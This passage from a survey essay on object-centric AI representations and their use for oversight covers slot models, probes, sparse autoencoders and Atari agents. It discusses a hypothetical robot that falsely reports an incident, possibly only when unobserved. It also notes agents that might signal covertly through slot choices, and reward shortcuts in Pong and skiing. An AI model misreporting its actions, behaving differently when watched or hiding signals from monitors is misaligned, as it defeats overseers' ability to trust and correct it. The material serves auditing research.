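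In Pong, the tree chose its moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The team then found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%, so an agent could do very well by copying its opponent. Heat maps of decisions by ordinary agents, which play from the screen, gave no hint of this because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible.

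To test this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their own agents and the ordinary ones both fell to about the level of random play. The team then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

This is stronger evidence than the inspection of the grey cube because the reading led to a prediction that came true. The reading also revealed a shortcut that the team hadn't planted. But it provides little evidence about learned concepts, since the objects came almost without error from the game's memory and people had chosen all the properties and relations. In a harsher test, the team hid 5% of the objects at random and shifted the positions of the rest by a few pixels. Versions of the agents that kept the neural network instead of the tree learned about as well as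 before in every game except one.

Readable concepts don't guarantee a good correction, either. In a skiing game, the team rewarded an agent for staying close to both flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, so the team had to add a reward for speed.

### Asking people

In all these experiments, the researchers or their programs acted as the user. In *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025) asked other people to take that role. Their system, OCEAN, learns slots and trains two agents to classify a picture together. The agents take turns picking a slot and naming a class, typically until they agree with enough confidence. The explanation consists of the objects they picked, and nobody names any concepts.

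Participants saw explanations from OCEAN and four other methods and guessed which class the model had chosen. Among the other methods, LIME, Grad-CAM and Gradient SHAP highlight the parts of a picture that affected an ordinary classifier. Some pictures were simple ones of flat shapes, and the others came from CLEVR-Hans7. Participants also rated six statements from 1 to 5, including one that the explanation would help them find errors or biases.

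| Explanation | Right guesses, simple pictures | Right guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 | Would help find errors | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 100% | 100% | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 92% | 100% | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 96% | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Gradient SHAP | 65% | 100% | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM with slots | 85% | 81% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

People clearly liked seeing whole objects, but on the statement closest to an auditor's job, OCEAN beat LIME by only 0.1. The paper doesn't give the number of participants or test whether the differences could be due to chance. Participants also only had to guess what the model had decided, not find or correct a fault.

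OCEAN scored between 53% and 55% on the CLEVR-Hans3 test pictures, where the cube's colour varies, while a plain classifier using slots scored between 86% and 89%. Teoh and colleagues think OCEAN confused objects of the same shape because its slots mixed colour, size and shape. OCEAN's explanations, like heat maps, don't show which property of an object mattered.

The agents' choices may also leak information about the rest of the picture. Each agent sees every slot before it starts picking, but the part that names the class receives only the slots that the agents pick. Since both agents earn a reward for the right class, they could learn to send signals through which slots they pick and in what order. On the simple pictures, between 22% and 27% of the slots they picked contained no object. The agents may just be choosing poorly, but an auditor could test for such signals by replacing the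 empty slots with other empty ones and checking whether the answer changes.

| System | Where the objects come from | Who names the concepts | Did outside participants take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Concept Binder* | Learned without labels | A reader, from examples | No |
| *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* | Supplied by pretrained models | Pretrained models, from a fixed vocabulary | No |
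| Atari agents of Delfosse and colleagues | Supplied from the game's memory | The researchers | No |
| OCEAN, from Teoh and colleagues | Learned without object labels | Nobody | Yes, in a survey |

No system in the table combines learned objects, named concepts and outside participants who try to correct the model. A controlled study could use models with a known shortcut, such as the grey cube shortcut, and randomly assign people to see codes, cropped objects or heat maps. It would count how many people found the shortcut and how many reported faults that weren't there, then measure whether each person's correction improved the model on new pictures.

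## How much of oversight an object inventory could cover

So far, people have mostly inspected learned concepts in small models that sort pictures of coloured blocks. How much these methods could help with the AI systems that people rely on depends on whether those systems contain anything like slots and how many of an overseer's questions are about objects.

### Where slots are in use

Slots seem to be rare outside research. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, contrast slot models with mainstream vision models, which have no explicit mechanism for separating objects and can only learn to do so from their training data. They add that slot attention is harder to train and scale because it is a module outside the transformer, the standard design for large models. An auditor shouldn't expect to find slots in the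 leading commercial systems, although this isn't direct evidence about those systems, whose makers publish few details of their designs.

Researchers are testing slots in agents that plan. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues, 2026) describes COMET, an agent that learns by trial and error and chooses each action by searching through predicted futures. A slot model divides each image into objects, and another network predicts how each action would change every slot.

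COMET also gives each slot a relevance score between 0 and 1. The part of the network that picks actions multiplies its attention to each slot by that slot's score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose it puts 0.3 of its attention on a target cube, 0.5 on a distracting object and 0.2 on its own contents. If the cube's relevance score is 0.9 and the distracting object's is 0.1, these weights become 0.27, 0.05 and 0.2, or 0.52, 0.10 and 0.38 after rescaling.

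A list of objects with a relevance score beside each is close to what an auditor would ask for. However, the team cautions that the scores are learned weights, not measurements of cause and effect. An object with a low score may still have had an influence, because the slots exchange information before the scores are applied. By then, the distraction may already have altered the cube's entry.

On eight simulated tasks, including robot manipulation and a shooting game, COMET scored higher on average early in training than rivals that use slots and rivals that don't. It did best on visually simple tasks. It did only moderately well at lifting a block and pushing a cube, probably because the slot model sometimes put the cube and the background in one slot. On two simulated robot tasks, an earlier system, ObjectZero, did about as well as the slotless planner it was based on. In *Object-Centric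 World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) call the difficulty of dividing realistic scenes into objects "a major barrier" to using ObjectZero in the real world.

### Outlines without slots

Rubinstein and colleagues propose replacing slots with separately encoded crops of each object. They compared the object outlines from two segmentation models with those from slot models on the MOVi-C and MOVi-E datasets.

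| Method | Learned from human-drawn outlines | MOVi-C, FG-ARI | MOVi-C, mBO | MOVi-E, FG-ARI | MOVi-E, mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | No | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | No | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | No | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | Yes | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| Segment Anything | Yes | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

DINOSAUR scores lower on MOVi-C here than in earlier comparisons, probably because this version was trained on photographs rather than MOVi scenes. The segmentation models weren't trained on those scenes either, yet their mBO on MOVi-E was more than twice that of the best slot model. There is a strong case against slots for anyone who only needs good outlines and doesn't mind using human labels.

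The team also tested whether separating objects stops a classifier from relying on misleading backgrounds. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, a land bird may appear over water. Each picture produces many crops, so the system has to choose one to classify. One rule picks the crop with the highest average certainty across five classifiers. Another picks the crop where the classifier gives the right answer the highest probability, so it works only if someone supplies that answer. The second rule always classifies the picture correctly if the classifier gives the right answer a probability above one half on at least one crop.

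The table shows accuracy with CLIP as the classifier. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the figure is CLIP's accuracy on whichever group of pictures it classified worst.

| Test | Whole picture | Slot outlines, most certain crop | HQES outlines, most certain crop | HQES outlines, crop chosen using the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 83.8% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
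| ImageNet-9 | 91.9% | 84.0% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 52.4% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The impressive figures in the last column come from the rule that uses the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues say they use this rule to measure the quality of the separated objects, not as a practical method. Without the answer, the gain on Waterbirds shrinks to about three points, and on ImageNet-9 cropping makes the classifier worse. The improvement on ImageNet-D is large either way. These results fit the team's view that choosing the right object is now the harder problem.

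Cropping can also help an investigator find the cause of an error. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on animals in unusual places, such as polar bears on dirt, than on animals in their usual surroundings. Greying out the backgrounds still left a gap of 8.5 to 8.8 points, so something else about the pictures must explain more than half of the original gap.

If a robot's own network processes the whole camera image, running a segmentation model beside it gives an overseer a list of what is in the scene, not what the robot detected. Better outlines wouldn't fix this, because the overseer could see a perfect outline of a pedestrian the robot had missed. To list what the robot detected, engineers would have to rebuild it to work from the crops or find representations of objects inside its existing network.

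### Objects inside ordinary networks

Li and colleagues looked for objects inside ordinary networks using probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal numbers. DINOv2 divides each of their photographs into 1,369 patches. Given the vectors x and y for two patches, their best probe estimates the probability that both belong to the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The learned matrices W₁ and W₂ pick out the parts of the vectors that matter for grouping, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1.

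On DINOv2-Large, the probe was right 90.2% of the time. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs of patches come from different objects, so the probe made nearly two-thirds fewer errors than that strategy. It scored 84.2% on a network trained to classify labelled images, 82.9% on CLIP, and only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Information about objects can therefore arise without slots, but it depends on what the network is trained to do.

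The team then scrambled this information by shuffling the part of the vectors that the probe reads among the patches of each image. After they retrained a small network to outline things from the altered vectors, the average overlap between its outlines and human-drawn ones fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for whole classes. DINO's training error rose from 0.618 to 0.675, which suggests that grouping patches by object helps with the task DINO was learning. However, the shuffling may have damaged other information too if the probe doesn't cleanly separate grouping information from everything else in the vectors.

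A later study found large gaps in what such probes detect. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the answer changes with the distance d between two patches of the same object, and fitted the curve

P(same object) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

On COCO photographs, DINOv3 had a floor c of about 0.43 and a range λ of about 5.5 patches, so the part of the probability above the floor shrinks by nearly two-thirds with every 5.5 patches of distance. The average probability was 0.69 for the closest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, so the probe leaned slightly towards calling distant parts of one object "different". In another set of photographs, it recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more.

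The probe also correctly separated objects of the same kind 12 to 13 points less often than objects of different kinds, even after Singal allowed for distance or size. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a picture of several red cars. The middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped them together.

A probe's results don't directly give people a list of objects to read. People chose what the probe would predict, which is whether two patches belong to the same object, and drew the outlines used to train it. A photograph with 1,369 patches has 936,396 pairs, and the predictions for them may be inconsistent. For a long bus, the probe might link the front to the middle and the middle to the back, but not the front to the back. Someone then has to decide whether to list one bus or two. Even then, the probe doesn't show whether the network represents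 the object as a bus, as moving or as full of people.

This information may still be useful for correction. When Li and colleagues replaced the grouping part of each vector with the average for its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%. The gain was small and required the correct outlines, but it shows that people can change how an ordinary network groups things without adding slots.

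### A dictionary of features

Sparse autoencoders offer a different way to get an inventory from an existing network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's vectors using a long dictionary of features. Its encoder gives every feature a score for a particular vector, then keeps a few of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild the original vector x by adding up the dictionary's vectors dₖ, each multiplied by its score zₖ:

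x ≈ b + Σₖ zₖdₖ

Here b is a learned constant. Training reduces the difference between the two sides. Only a few features can be active at once, so each tends to specialise, and a person can guess its meaning from the patches that activate it most strongly.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, with eight active for each patch. A photograph of 256 patches can therefore have up to 2,048 active entries, although many will be repeats. That is far more than a person could read for every decision, so an auditor would need to pick out the features that affected the answer.

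*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is probably the largest effort to name such features. Its team labelled about 6,600 features from three networks, 200 from each layer. The paper charts the categories by layer but doesn't report what share of the features overall people could name. In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated samples as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the network's raw numbers in every layer. The middle layers, which had features for things such as the narrow space between two objects, were the hardest to interpret.

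Many features don't follow objects. The categories in that study include lines, colours, textures and positions in the image, and even the "object" category covers the sky, the ground and a dog's nose. Fel and colleagues found features for borders and depth, as well as some that, when a particular kind of object is present, respond everywhere except on that object. A classifier might recognise a rabbit partly from a feature that responds across all the grass around it. An auditor who saw a heat map of that feature could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model was relying on grass.

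People have nevertheless used these dictionaries to correct networks. Pictures of freight cars often include graffiti, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports a graffiti feature that contributed to a network's "freight car" decision. The study removed misleading features like this one for seven classes, each identified from a single image. The network then got better at telling real members of a class from pictures with only the misleading feature. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while its overall accuracy hardly changed. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation to be understandable, testable by experiment and precise enough to change what a model does. The graffiti feature meets all three conditions, even though it comes from a network without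 slots.

Choosing a trustworthy dictionary is harder. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) describe how one concept can split across several features, so that "striped belly" becomes one feature for stripes and another for bellies. They made pairs of images that differ in one labelled property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so the team recommends a moderate size.

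Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had a language model guess each feature's meaning from captions of the patches that activate it. A language model then used that guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other patches. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with the standard measures of interpretability, and those measures did not correlate with each other. An auditor therefore can't rely on any one of these scores to choose a dictionary. Fel and colleagues also note that ordinary sparse autoencoders find inconsistent features from one training run to the next. They reduced the inconsistency by requiring every dictionary vector to be a blend of vectors that the model produces.

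A dictionary's "dog" feature can be active on every patch of two dogs without showing that there are two. A slot can isolate one of the dogs, but without any label for what it contains. The two methods could be combined by outlining each object and listing the features active inside the outline. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* does something similar with words for cropped objects. None of these studies tested whether the combined list would help a person find faults.

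### Questions with and without an outline

Even a perfect list of objects would answer only some of an overseer's questions. The table gives examples for a delivery robot.

| Question | What the list could show | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Did it see the traffic light? | An entry for the light, perhaps with its colour | Whether the light affected its driving |
| Did it follow the no-entry rule? | An entry for the sign, and the robot's position | Whether it has learned the rule or just avoids red discs |
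| What is its goal? | Which objects affect its choices | What result it is working towards |
| What does it plan to do? | In a planner like COMET, the predicted future of each object | Steps that don't move any object, such as sending a message |

Suppose a robot hits a person who walked behind a parked van and stepped out a few seconds later. An overseer could check whether the robot had an entry for the person, whether the entry survived while they were hidden, and where the robot predicted they would be. The overseer could then delete the entry in a replay and see whether the planned route changes. If there was no entry, engineers need to improve perception or tracking. If there was an entry but deleting it doesn't change the route, the fault is in the planner, and better cameras won't help. Engineers couldn't distinguish these two faults using only an ordinary recording of the street.

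This would work only if the slots were much more reliable than they are now. In iSEE's tests on driving videos, cars that disappeared returned to their old slot less than half the time. Two people walking together might also share a slot.

If the person had been behind the van since before the robot arrived, a correct list would not include them. A careful driver still slows down beside a parked van because someone might be behind it. That possibility isn't an object in the scene, so a complete inventory could omit the reason to slow down.

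Suppose the robot knocks over a bicycle and then reports that it touched nothing. The list can help show what the robot had registered. If the list has no entry for the bicycle, the false report may be a mistake. If the entry shows the bicycle upright before the robot passed and lying flat afterwards, the robot had information that contradicts its report.

The inventory doesn't show why the report left this out. The part of the robot that writes reports may never have received the information. Training may have taught the robot to leave out incidents by rewarding reports without them. Or the robot may leave out incidents only when nobody is likely to check. The inventory would be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an overseer would have to trace what information reaches the part that writes reports, and compare the reports the robot writes when it has reason to think someone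 will check them with the reports it writes when it doesn't.

A similar problem arises with goals. The Pong agent had an accurate list of objects, and people found its fault only when they read the rule it applied to those objects.

### Extending objects to abstract ideas

Many AI systems never process a visual scene. A model that writes software or answers questions may receive only text, so an inventory of visible objects would be empty. A broader inventory could still be useful if something like a slot can represent a promise, a plan or a person in a story.

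Greff and colleagues' definition of an object allows for this, because it depends on how useful a unit is as a building block, not on whether it has an outline. Research on language models also offers some support. Li and colleagues describe work by Feng and Steinhardt and by Dai and colleagues, who found that language models link attributes to their subjects with a compact internal code. If a text says that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, changing the code can swap which city the model assigns to each person. That is quite close to an editable entry for each person, although nobody built slots into the model.

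Gärdenfors's work suggests that a unit designed to track an object may not suit an action or a plan if places, actions and objects each stay the same under different changes. Fel and colleagues question whether concepts are separate items. They propose that the vector for an image patch combines positions relative to typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. On this view, "brown" is a region that blends into neighbouring colours. Their evidence comes from images, but honesty seems even less likely to have a clear boundary, since a report can be false, misleading, incomplete or just badly worded.

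Researchers can check an object's boundary by pulling on it, watching it move or asking people to draw around it, but none of these tests works for a goal. Checking honesty requires comparing what a model represents with its statements to people, so even an entry clearly labelled "honest" would not show whether those statements match what the model represents.
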